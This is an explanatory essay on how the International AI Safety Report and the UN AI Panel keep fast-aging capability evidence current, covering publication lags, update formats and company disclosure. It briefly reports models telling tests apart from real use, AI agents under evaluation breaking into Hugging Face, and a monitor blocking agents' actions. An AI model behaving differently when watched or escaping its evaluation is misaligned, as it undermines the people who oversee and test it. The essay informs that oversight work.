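# Keeping an annual international AI risk assessment current when the evidence is private and changes fast

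## The two annual assessments and how an edition is made

Two annual assessments, each written for governments by an international group of experts, summarise the evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and first appeared in full in January 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a standing United Nations body of 40 experts, released its first report in July 2026. Both assessments draw mainly on other people's research, and neither recommends policies.

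Much of the concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and summarise a contract, whereas older systems each did one job. A few companies build frontier models, release new ones every few months and hold much of the evidence about them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second edition of the Safety Report that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

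### The Safety Report

After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on the safety of advanced AI. A notice on the project's principles and procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (UK government, 2024), commits the writers to an open process and a fair account of expert disagreement. An interim report by 75 experts was published in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, with contributions from 96 experts (Bengio, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025), followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. The second edition was published on 3 February 2026. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) puts the number of experts at over 100 and links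 the timing to a summit in India later that month. So far, summit dates seem to have determined when the reports are published, regardless of the state of the evidence.

The 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It keeps to what Bengio and colleagues call "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as misuse in cyberattacks or weapons development, loss of human control over AI systems, and disruption of labour markets. They say they narrowed the scope because uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, which makes careful synthesis most useful there, and because the UN Panel was about to take on the broader questions. A topic's absence from the 2026 edition is therefore not evidence that the problem has eased.

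No third edition had come out by early October 2026, and nobody appears to have announced a release date. The UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* now directs readers to the project's own website for future reports. If the team keeps to its annual schedule, the next edition would come out in early 2027.

### The UN Panel

The UN Panel came out of a longer diplomatic process. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, a temporary advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed it in 2024, and member states took up the idea that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. In resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it asked for one annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive",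 and for thematic briefs (short reports on single issues) as the Panel sees fit. The mandate does not cover military uses of AI.

An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. They serve in a personal capacity. Their term runs to 11 February 2029, according to *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, a notice from IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

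They then had four months to produce the report. The Panel released it on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum in Geneva that it was meant to inform. The members called it preliminary, which seems fair given the schedule. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers seven domains, including AI science and security, health and education, the economy, human rights and child safety. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That leaves ten months between the two reports.

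The two assessments therefore divide the field roughly by breadth. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, so a finding that appears in both does not count as two independent confirmations.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups describe the same predicament for governments, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about the resulting risks comes slowly. Policymakers have to choose between acting on thin evidence, which may entrench a measure that does not work, and waiting for conclusive data, which may leave people exposed in the meantime and arrive too late to act on.

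Biological weapons are a risk for which waiting for conclusive evidence is dangerous. During 2025, several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. Nobody had shown that a novice could succeed with a model's help, and the most conclusive demonstration would have been an actual attack. The developers had to decide without proof because, in a case like this, testing can establish little more in time than that the risk cannot be ruled out.

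A legislature could have made the opposite error in 2023 by writing a rule that applied only to models above a certain size, on the theory that bigger models were more capable. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues report, capability gains were coming increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. The rule would still be in force, but it would miss a good part of what it was written to cover.

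The dilemma is more serious for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities robust by now. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. They narrowed the 2026 edition partly because of this difference, since a synthesis helps policymakers most where they cannot look at a record of past harm.

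Besides acting or waiting, governments and researchers can produce the missing evidence, and each edition lists gaps for that purpose. They may need to work quickly. When a new model surprised Bengio shortly before the 2025 edition was published, he called research on its implications an urgent priority for "the coming weeks and months". A yearly publication can include a call for work at that speed, but it will report the results late.

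### What the evidence consists of

Three kinds of material recur throughout both assessments. The most common is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. The 2025 edition charted scores on four of them: FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), ARC-AGI (abstract reasoning), AIME (a mathematics competition for strong students) and SWE-bench (real software problems). Benchmarks are easy to repeat and to plot over time, but a high score often overstates how useful a system will be in practice, because test questions leave out many of the complications of real work. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and performance in use the evaluation gap. This gap has become harder to close because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

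A system card is a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. It is often the first detailed account of a new frontier model, and for some questions the only one. Its contents are self-reported evidence until someone outside the company repeats the work.

The time horizon is meant to express capability in a unit that a non-specialist can grasp. Researchers collect tasks, measure how long skilled people need for each, and find the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. A time horizon should be quoted with its success rate, because accepting more failures makes the horizon longer. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision) can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under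 ten minutes a year earlier. In a press release the same day, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report mentions software tasks of "multiple hours". The figures probably differ because "reliably" refers to a high success rate, while the longer horizon allows the agent to fail about half the time.

### Making the 2026 edition

Planning for the second edition began almost as soon as the first was out and ran from February to July 2025. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had been lead writer and scientific lead of the first edition, were appointed as advisers to the chair for this phase. The team consulted widely on scope and settled on the narrower focus. It also arranged for the Forecasting Research Institute to supply capability forecasts and for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to supply scenarios. If planning finished on schedule,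 the outline was about half a year old when readers first saw it in February 2026.

A team of just over 30 people drafted the edition. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers, and three chapter leads worked under them. The team also included four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most members came from universities and research organisations. The writers used scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025, the edition's evidence cut-off.

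Review then took place in two rounds. External specialists first read early drafts in their fields. The team then assembled a consolidated draft and sent it to three sets of readers: the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations; a group of 24 senior advisers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan; and representatives of civil society and industry, including several companies that build frontier models. This order lets specialists catch technical errors in a section before the larger, more political readership sees the whole draft.

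None of these readers could veto anything. The writing team took up comments "where appropriate", in the words of Bengio and colleagues. The writers, led by Bengio, jointly had full discretion over the content, and Bengio bears ultimate responsibility for it. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. Under the project's principles, the writers should work towards consensus and can note dissenting views where differences persist. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. It is therefore the considered judgement of a writing team that heard many objections, rather than a negotiated statement that the commenters have endorsed.

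Two months passed between the cut-off and publication. That is quick for a 220-page document (the length given in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the chair at the launch), but it can still be too slow. Writing for the first edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI shared early results for its o3 model, which did markedly better than any earlier model on several of the hardest benchmarks. On one test of abstract reasoning, it scored at a level that Bengio and many others had until recently thought out of reach. The chapters stayed the same, but Bengio added a note at the front telling readers to bear in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended. There was no public information yet on how o3 performed in real use, he pointed out, so he could say that the situation had changed but not by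 how much. Both groups have since looked for ways to publish between editions. The Safety Report's team issues short Key Updates, and the UN Panel has its thematic briefs.

### The governments behind the advisory panel

Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. Nine are in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Switzerland, Germany, the Netherlands and Ukraine) and nine in Asia and the Pacific (China, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Indonesia, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand). The others are Israel, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, four countries in the Americas (Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile) and three in Africa (Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria). The European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated one adviser each.

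The United States is missing, though it was one of the 30 countries that nominated advisers for the 2025 edition. Its adviser then was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. The UK government's list of advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, updated on 4 July 2025, still includes an American, Abby Warren of the same department, so the change came in the seven months before publication. Bengio has said that the United States commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Its reasons are not public.

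The lack of a US government representative on the advisory panel probably had little effect on the text, because advisers only comment, and American academics were among the writers and American AI companies among the reviewers. But panel members are also supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries, and the US government, which has the most direct authority over several of the leading developers, no longer has anyone in that role. The two Americans on the 40-member UN Panel do not fill it, because they do not represent their government.

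### How the IPCC does it

The obvious model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1990. When the UK government announced the Safety Report's guiding principles, it said they were inspired by best practice from initiatives including the IPCC. But the AI assessments work quite differently from the IPCC's in three respects.

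The IPCC works far more slowly, in cycles of about five to seven years. Its sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. That cycle's volume on physical science came out in August 2021 and drew on papers that journals had accepted by the end of January. A six-month delay does little harm when the quantities being assessed, such as ocean warming, change over decades, but in an AI assessment it could span more than one generation of frontier models.

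Governments also have much more control over the IPCC's text. Scientists write the long underlying chapters, but delegates from the member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with the authors present to ensure that the wording stays true to the chapters. This takes days of negotiation and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved every line finds it hard to dispute the science afterwards. The AI assessments give up that benefit. Safety Report writers keep full discretion, and the United Nations states that the UN Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. When the United States refused to back the Safety Report in early 2026, the report lost one government's support but still came out on time. Under a consensus rule, that refusal could have delayed the report or forced changes to it.

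The remaining difference, probably the most troublesome for an annual assessment, is in the literature. IPCC reports draw mostly on peer-reviewed papers, and much of the underlying data is public, so a sceptical reader can obtain a temperature series and reanalyse it. An AI assessment has to rely in part on what companies choose to release about their own products, often before anyone else has reviewed it. This evidence can't always be checked later either. A climate record from 1990 can still be reanalysed, but once a company withdraws a model that it never released for others to run, nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

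## How quickly an edition goes out of date

In the February 2026 edition of the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, with an 80% success rate. They used a measure from the research organisation METR. On that measure, the longest tasks that the best agents could complete at the same success rate took a person 1.5 hours as of 20 April and 3 hours 6 minutes as of 8 May. The May figure, three months after publication, was about six times the one in the edition.

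Some of that increase may not be progress, because METR had changed its set of test tasks since the half-hour measurement, and a different set can give the same model a different result. The change of tasks alone probably doesn't explain a sixfold increase, though. The record also rises unevenly, because it changes only when someone tests a model that beats it. Between April and May, it doubled in 18 days.

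### Published figures against later results

The half-hour figure seems to have been about six months old when the February edition came out, although the evidence cut-off was the end of November 2025, only two months before publication. The chapter on current capabilities, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that the most capable systems succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours and 80% of the time on tasks of 25 minutes. But *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an October 2025 opinion piece by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, had already put the 50% figure at over two hours and dated it to August. "Now" in the February edition therefore seems to mean roughly August 2025.

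Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 very hard questions written by experts in over 100 subjects, have also risen a long way. According to the first Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025, the best models answered about 26% of the questions correctly as of August, up from less than 5% for models released in early 2024. By September 2026 the best score was 61.4%. That score covers only the text questions, so the comparison is rough, but the Key Update's figure is clearly out of date.

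In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported a leading score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems take expert mathematicians hours or days. Phillips (2026) writes in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* that the UN Panel's July 2026 report showed performance rising from 19% to 88% in one year. Both sets of figures point to a rapid rise, but they should not be read as a single series because FrontierMath has tiers of different difficulty and the figures may not refer to the same one.

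In all these cases the older figure was too low. An out-of-date edition will usually understate what AI systems can do, and it may also make safeguards look more adequate than they are. At the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio told Transformer that language models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. If he is right, the gap between capabilities and defences has widened since the cut-off, and a reader who relies on the edition will underestimate it.

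The team had met the problem before, when OpenAI's o3 results arrived after the cut-off for the January 2025 edition. Bengio added a note at the front saying the results suggested that progress might stay fast or accelerate, and that giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem might overcome earlier limitations. He also cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released that month, as a sign that researchers were bringing down the cost of this approach. He thought the trends could have "profound implications" for AI risks. He named cyberattacks, biological attacks, labour markets, loss of control and energy use among the areas affected, but did not revise the assessment of any of them.

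This was a reasonable response with only a few weeks left. A fuller treatment came in the first Key Update, nine months later. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed that reasoning models, a recent development with uncertain implications in January, had by then become unremarkable tools that millions of people used every day.

### A model of the lag

The publication schedule affects how far an edition understates current capabilities. If some measure of capability doubles every D months, evidence that is L months old understates it by a factor of 2^(L/D).

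Take a doubling time of four months and a yearly edition whose evidence is two months old on the day it comes out. On that day the figure is already too low by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4. Just before the next edition the evidence is 14 months old, and the factor has grown to 2^(14/4), or about 11. The average over the year comes from integrating the factor over the gap between publications. If that gap is T months, the result is:

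average = D / (T × ln 2) × (2^((2 + T)/D) − 2^(2/D))

The average is about 4.8 for a yearly edition and a four-month doubling time. The table gives the same calculation for other schedules and a slower doubling time.

| Doubling time | Schedule | Factor on release | Factor just before the next publication | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Yearly | 1.4 | 11.3 | 4.8 |
| 4 months | Half-yearly | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
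| 4 months | Quarterly | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 7 months | Yearly | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 7 months | Half-yearly | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 7 months | Quarterly | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that the 80% time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. The UN Panel gave a doubling time of four to seven months for the complexity of tasks, according to Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026), a Hungarian news report on its findings. Recent growth looks closer to the fast end of that range. The first Key Update reports that the 50% time horizon rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, which implies a doubling time of about four and a half months at most.

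Publishing more often helps more than shortening the delay before publication. With a four-month doubling time, removing the two-month delay for review and production while still publishing once a year would lower the average factor from 4.8 to about 3.4. Keeping the delay and publishing twice a year would lower it to 2.5. With a seven-month doubling time, the average would be 1.9 for yearly editions without the delay and 1.7 for twice-yearly editions with it. A team that wants to stay current therefore has little reason to cut its review rounds, as long as it can go through them more often.

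The age of the individual figures also matters. If a number is six months old on release, as the half-hour figure seems to have been, the yearly average doubles from 4.8 to about 9.5. Updating the main figures just before the text is finalized would be an easy improvement.

In early October 2026, the evidence in the 2026 edition is at least ten months old. Under the model, its time-horizon figures would be too low by a factor of about 2.7 if the doubling time is seven months, and about 5.7 if it is four months. Most of the uncertainty comes from the doubling time, and researchers can estimate a recent change in the trend only after several new AI models have come out.

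### Where the model fails

The calculation assumes steady exponential growth, but the April and May figures show that the real record moves in jumps. It also assumes that people consult an edition evenly over the year. If most officials read it at its launch, the error is smallest when they read it, and the large factors apply mainly to those who cite it months later.

A careful reader can also correct for a figure's age, but only if they know when it was measured. Someone who dated the half-hour figure to August 2025 and assumed it doubled every seven months would have expected about 1 hour 13 minutes by early May 2026, or about 2 hours 23 minutes if it doubled every four months. Both estimates are below METR's 3 hours 6 minutes, but closer to it than half an hour is. The first Key Update dates its exam score "As of August 2025", while the 2026 edition says only "now" for the half-hour claim.

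Many findings do not grow exponentially. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so an exponential model fails as scores approach that limit. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that leading models rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% in October 2025. A reader ten months behind would have been wrong by ten percentage points, which hardly matters for policy. By that stage the benchmark is also becoming less useful, because it can no longer distinguish between strong models.

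Evidence about effects on society tends to change more slowly. The October 2025 Key Update reported that headline figures for jobs and wages had changed little despite wide adoption of AI. The 2026 edition again reports no effect on overall employment, although it notes some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. A yearly schedule probably suits findings like these, since researchers need months to collect the data. Some statements barely go out of date. For example, it is still true, as it was in 2025, that developers cannot recall an openly released model.

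Statements about what AI cannot do may hold for years and then become false within weeks, so an average lag means little for them. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list five tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform: carrying out multi-day projects independently, writing text that almost never contains false statements, doing useful housework through a robot, solving mathematics and science problems that need novel insight, and performing as well in languages with little digital presence as in English. The item about mathematics looks the most likely to become false, given the rise in FrontierMath scores, though a high benchmark score does not by itself demonstrate novel insight.

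It can be hard to tell whether a statement has failed, as the assessment of loss of control shows. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks. In September, the UN Panel described a breach in which, in Bengio's words, the conditions for loss of control "came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The two texts do not flatly contradict each other, because they define the term differently. In February it covered scenarios with no clear path to regaining control, whereas the Panel used it for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Still, policymakers who read only the February edition would have had an outdated picture of how near the problem was.

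### Key Updates

The Safety Report's team created Key Updates because, Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first one, the field moves too quickly for a single yearly publication, and significant changes can happen within months, sometimes weeks. The first update, in October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for a few risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and the oversight of AI systems. The second, on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the title under which the UK government issued it. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press notice carried by the Australian news agency AAP, reports that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled during 2025, but that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain.

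An update is produced in much the same way as a full edition. A writing group of 16 worked on the October update under Clare and Prunkl, the government-nominated advisers gave technical feedback, and the senior advisers are listed as they are in the yearly volumes. This gives an update more authority than a blog post by the lead writers would have, but it also takes time. The main figures in the October update dated from August, so on release they were about as old as the newest evidence a full edition can include, and the benefit came from having an extra publication date.

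The October paper could have been better timed. With the assumptions used above and a four-month doubling time, an update nine months after a yearly edition lowers the average factor from 4.8 to about 3.0, while an update at six months would lower it to 2.5. The November paper came out only ten weeks before the 2026 edition. It covered a different subject from the October paper, but governments still received three publications within about four months, after waiting nine months for the first.

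No Key Update appears to have followed the 2026 edition as of early October 2026. *Second key update* (2025), a web page from Australia's Department of Industry last revised on 1 June 2026, describes the November paper as the second of two since January 2025. The team may still be preparing a third, since only eight months have passed since the February edition and the first update came nine months after the previous edition. If none comes before the next full edition, the Safety Report will have returned to a purely yearly schedule in a year when its figures are already badly out of date.

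### Thematic briefs

The UN Panel has used its own short format, the thematic brief. The first, released on 21 September 2026, covered a breach that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). A yearly report could not have covered the breach before May 2027, when the next one is due. The Panel published its brief within a couple of months, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

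To publish quickly, the Panel released an "advance unedited version". The label does not show that members skipped any scientific review, but later versions may differ in wording, so anyone who quotes the September text should give its date. The Panel also set the incident against wider research on AI agents and separated what the incident shows from possible future developments. It did not predict severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as evidence that systems would stay controllable. These distinctions matter more in a document that officials may read while an event is still in the news.

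Unlike a Key Update, a brief of this kind can give governments a considered reading of one event, but it leaves the July report's figures on benchmarks, adoption and employment unchanged. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on the page for its preliminary report that it will write briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues". It does not appear to have issued a second one yet, so it is too early to tell whether briefs will follow a plan or mostly respond to incidents. If they mostly respond to incidents, a rapid change that produces no dramatic event, such as a steady rise in persuasive ability, could go without an update for a year.

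### Review time and readers' capacity

Review causes delay, but it also catches claims that would otherwise have to be withdrawn. The October 2025 Key Update describes two studies that cast doubt on high benchmark scores. In one, models' output overlapped word for word with the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks, which suggested that the models had memorised some problems. In the other, the performance of reasoning models dropped by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. A team that added every high score within days would pass some misleading scores on to governments with the authority of an international panel.

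The time readers have also limits how often it is worth publishing. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis by a political risk research group, the 2026 edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references. Few ministers will read that much once, let alone every quarter. Officials who follow every publication have to work out which earlier statements each one replaces, and more publications make more of this work. Moving from two evenly spaced publications a year to four would lower the average factor from 2.5 to 1.9 with a four-month doubling time, and from 1.7 to 1.4 with a seven-month one, which is a modest gain for twice as much reading. Two a year look like a sensible compromise for capabilities, with an occasional brief when something cannot wait.

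### The narrower scope

Narrowing the scope also saves effort. The 2026 edition dropped topics such as bias and copyright, along with the 2025 edition's separate sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research. The chapters take up about 130 pages, down from about 185 in 2025. Differences in layout may account for part of the drop, but writers and reviewers clearly had less material to cover.

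Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to subjects at the frontier of capabilities, which change fastest, and dropped several slower-changing ones that would have suited a yearly schedule better. As a result, the average page probably goes out of date sooner than in the previous edition. The narrower scope helps keep the report current only if the team spends the time it saves on more frequent updates, and so far in 2026 it does not seem to have done so.

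The series has also not updated its coverage of the omitted topics. The Safety Report's latest coverage of copyright is in the 2025 edition, whose text was finalised in December 2024. The UN Panel's report covers much of the wider field, including environmental effects and human rights, and is the better starting point on those subjects. This division of labour works as long as both groups keep publishing and readers know which report to consult.

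### Living reviews and rules for updating

Neither group appears to have published a rule for when readers can expect a correction. Medicine has a model for this in the living systematic review. In a systematic review, reviewers gather the studies on a question by a method they set out beforehand, so that others can check what they included and why. If the review is living, they also repeat the search at fixed intervals, often every month, and add new studies as they appear.

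Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of health evidence, recommends the living format only when the question matters for current decisions, the existing evidence leaves real uncertainty, and new studies are likely to change the conclusion. The reviewers state in advance how often they will search and what will prompt a new version. They may simply note a small trial that agrees with earlier ones, but they rewrite the review when a trial could alter the conclusion or their confidence in it. Once the answer has settled, they can stop updating the review and move on to other work.

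Much of the Safety Report would meet those conditions. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues note that no comprehensive and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities exists, and they count their own work among the "static snapshots" available instead. They could borrow the rules without turning all 220 pages into a living document. For example, they might revise a headline figure once later results differ from it by a factor of two. If the evidence is two months old on release, a measure that doubles every four months would need revising about two months after publication, and one that doubles every seven months would need it after about five. A single well-checked counterexample would be enough to reopen a statement that AI cannot do something.

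The comparison with medicine has limits. Reviewers of a drug usually deal with one narrow question and trials that measure similar outcomes, and they can look up which trials are under way in public registries. An AI assessment covers hundreds of findings, its benchmarks change or become too easy within a year or two, and companies decide when to disclose a new model's results. Updating a figure after every record would also pick up noise, as the doubling in 18 days suggests. The team could reduce that risk by waiting for a second measurement, or a check by someone other than the developer, before changing a figure. It would also have to limit these updates to perhaps ten or twenty findings, because the experts who review the yearly edition could not reread the whole text every month.

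## What companies publish about their own systems

An assessment team usually needs newer evidence from a frontier model's developer before it can correct a figure about that model. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, cites the companies' own security analyses as evidence that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. A developer can read an attacker's exchanges with its model, while the victim sees only the attack and often cannot tell whether AI was involved.

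### What an assessor would want to know

An assessor would want company data on at least five subjects. Practice varies between companies, so the entries below describe what is typical.

| Subject | Public | Seen only by regulators or outside testers | Usually secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and data | General descriptions; a summary of training content where EU law applies | Technical documentation that EU officials can request | Exact computing power, full data sources, overlap between training data and tests |
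| Unreleased capabilities | Whatever the company chooses to announce | Scores for internal models, under a few agreements with testers | Methods behind the gains; at most companies, how many such models exist |
| Internal use | Headline figures, such as the share of code that AI writes | Summaries of the risks from internal use, filed with California | The work records behind the headline figures |
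| Safeguard failures | Selected incidents and counts of blocked actions | Serious incidents that developers must report by law | Near misses and minor failures |
| Use and misuse | Studies of sampled conversations; occasional reports on malicious users | Misuse serious enough to count as a reportable incident | Full logs |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it covered adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and test questions, which can inflate scores. Companies were also especially secretive about computing power, a rough guide to what a model can do, and some have stopped giving figures they once published. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10^23 operations, but in 2025 it gave no figure.

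Unreleased models add a delay that no publishing schedule can remove. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. It identified three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and was using internally, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a company uses a model for three months before announcing it, the public evidence on the company's capabilities is three months old when it appears.

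Anthropic has released unusually detailed numbers on its safeguards. An automated monitor checks what the company's own AI agents are about to do. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is roughly 21,000 blocked actions in a month. An assessor would most like to know how many harmful actions got past the monitor, which can't be worked out from the number it blocked. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

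Companies also publish some data on how customers use their models. Anthropic (2026) analyses conversations on its consumer website and traffic through its own interface for businesses, with a method designed to protect users' privacy. Nobody outside the company could produce this data, but Anthropic decides which questions to ask and when to publish the answers. The analysis also leaves out customers who reach Claude through another firm's cloud service.

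### What a reader can check in a system card

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for two configurations of one model. The company offers Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, with safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards, according to the *System Card* (2026).

Anyone with an account can check part of this. A researcher can run public benchmarks on Fable 5.1, compare the scores with those in the card, and see whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A large discrepancy would be a reason to ask how Anthropic ran its tests. But a refusal reveals little about what the model could do without the safeguard, which is what an assessor of biological or cyber risk needs to know. Only people with access to the less restricted configuration can measure that. Outsiders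 also cannot confirm results on the company's private test questions or find out whether it ran tests it did not report.

A system card's conclusions about risk are harder to check than its scores. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) relies partly on a comparison with Fable 5, an earlier model that the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 and found no new concerning properties related to alignment. Outsiders could test the comparison of capabilities because both models were on general release. But if the judgement on Fable 5 was wrong, the one on Opus 5 may be wrong too, so an assessor who cites the later card should also read the earlier one.

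Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 opens with a list of corrections. Anthropic had written that the model's training included only the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, and none of the test's other questions. It had also used the public test questions, after mixing the two sets and dividing them again. The company replaced the chart of public test scores with results from a semi-private set of questions that it had not trained on. Readers could not have found the original mistake without seeing the training data. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but an assessor who had copied the first version would have repeated the error. Citations to system cards should therefore give the date of the version used.

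Cards also differ in how much they contain. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading the much longer cards for two Claude models. A longer card usually gives critics more to object to, so an assessor who compared companies by the number of problems in their cards would risk penalising the more open ones.

### Measuring disclosure

The most systematic measure of what companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. They score each company on 100 indicators worth one point each. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including tests, safeguards and release decisions, and 36 concern its use and effects. One indicator is whether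 the company discloses misuse incidents, and another is whether it publishes enough code and prompts for others to repeat its risk tests.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, and none is among the leading frontier developers. An assessment of emerging risks needs evidence mostly from the companies that scored in the middle and at the bottom.

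The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which could include new disclosures, and this accounted for much of that year's rise. For 2025 they rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. Even so, some of the decline looks real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they once shared. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed computing power. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, though the new indicators may account for part of those drops.

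A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into reporting. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six. Companies that wrote their own tended to score higher. OpenAI submitted a report and Anthropic did not, yet Anthropic met almost every indicator that OpenAI met, as well as some that OpenAI missed.

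The index has two further limits as a source for an annual assessment. It records whether a company has disclosed something, and a false or vague figure can be hard to tell from a good one. It is also slow, with the 2025 edition taking a year to complete. That edition scored Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and their developers have since replaced all three with newer models.

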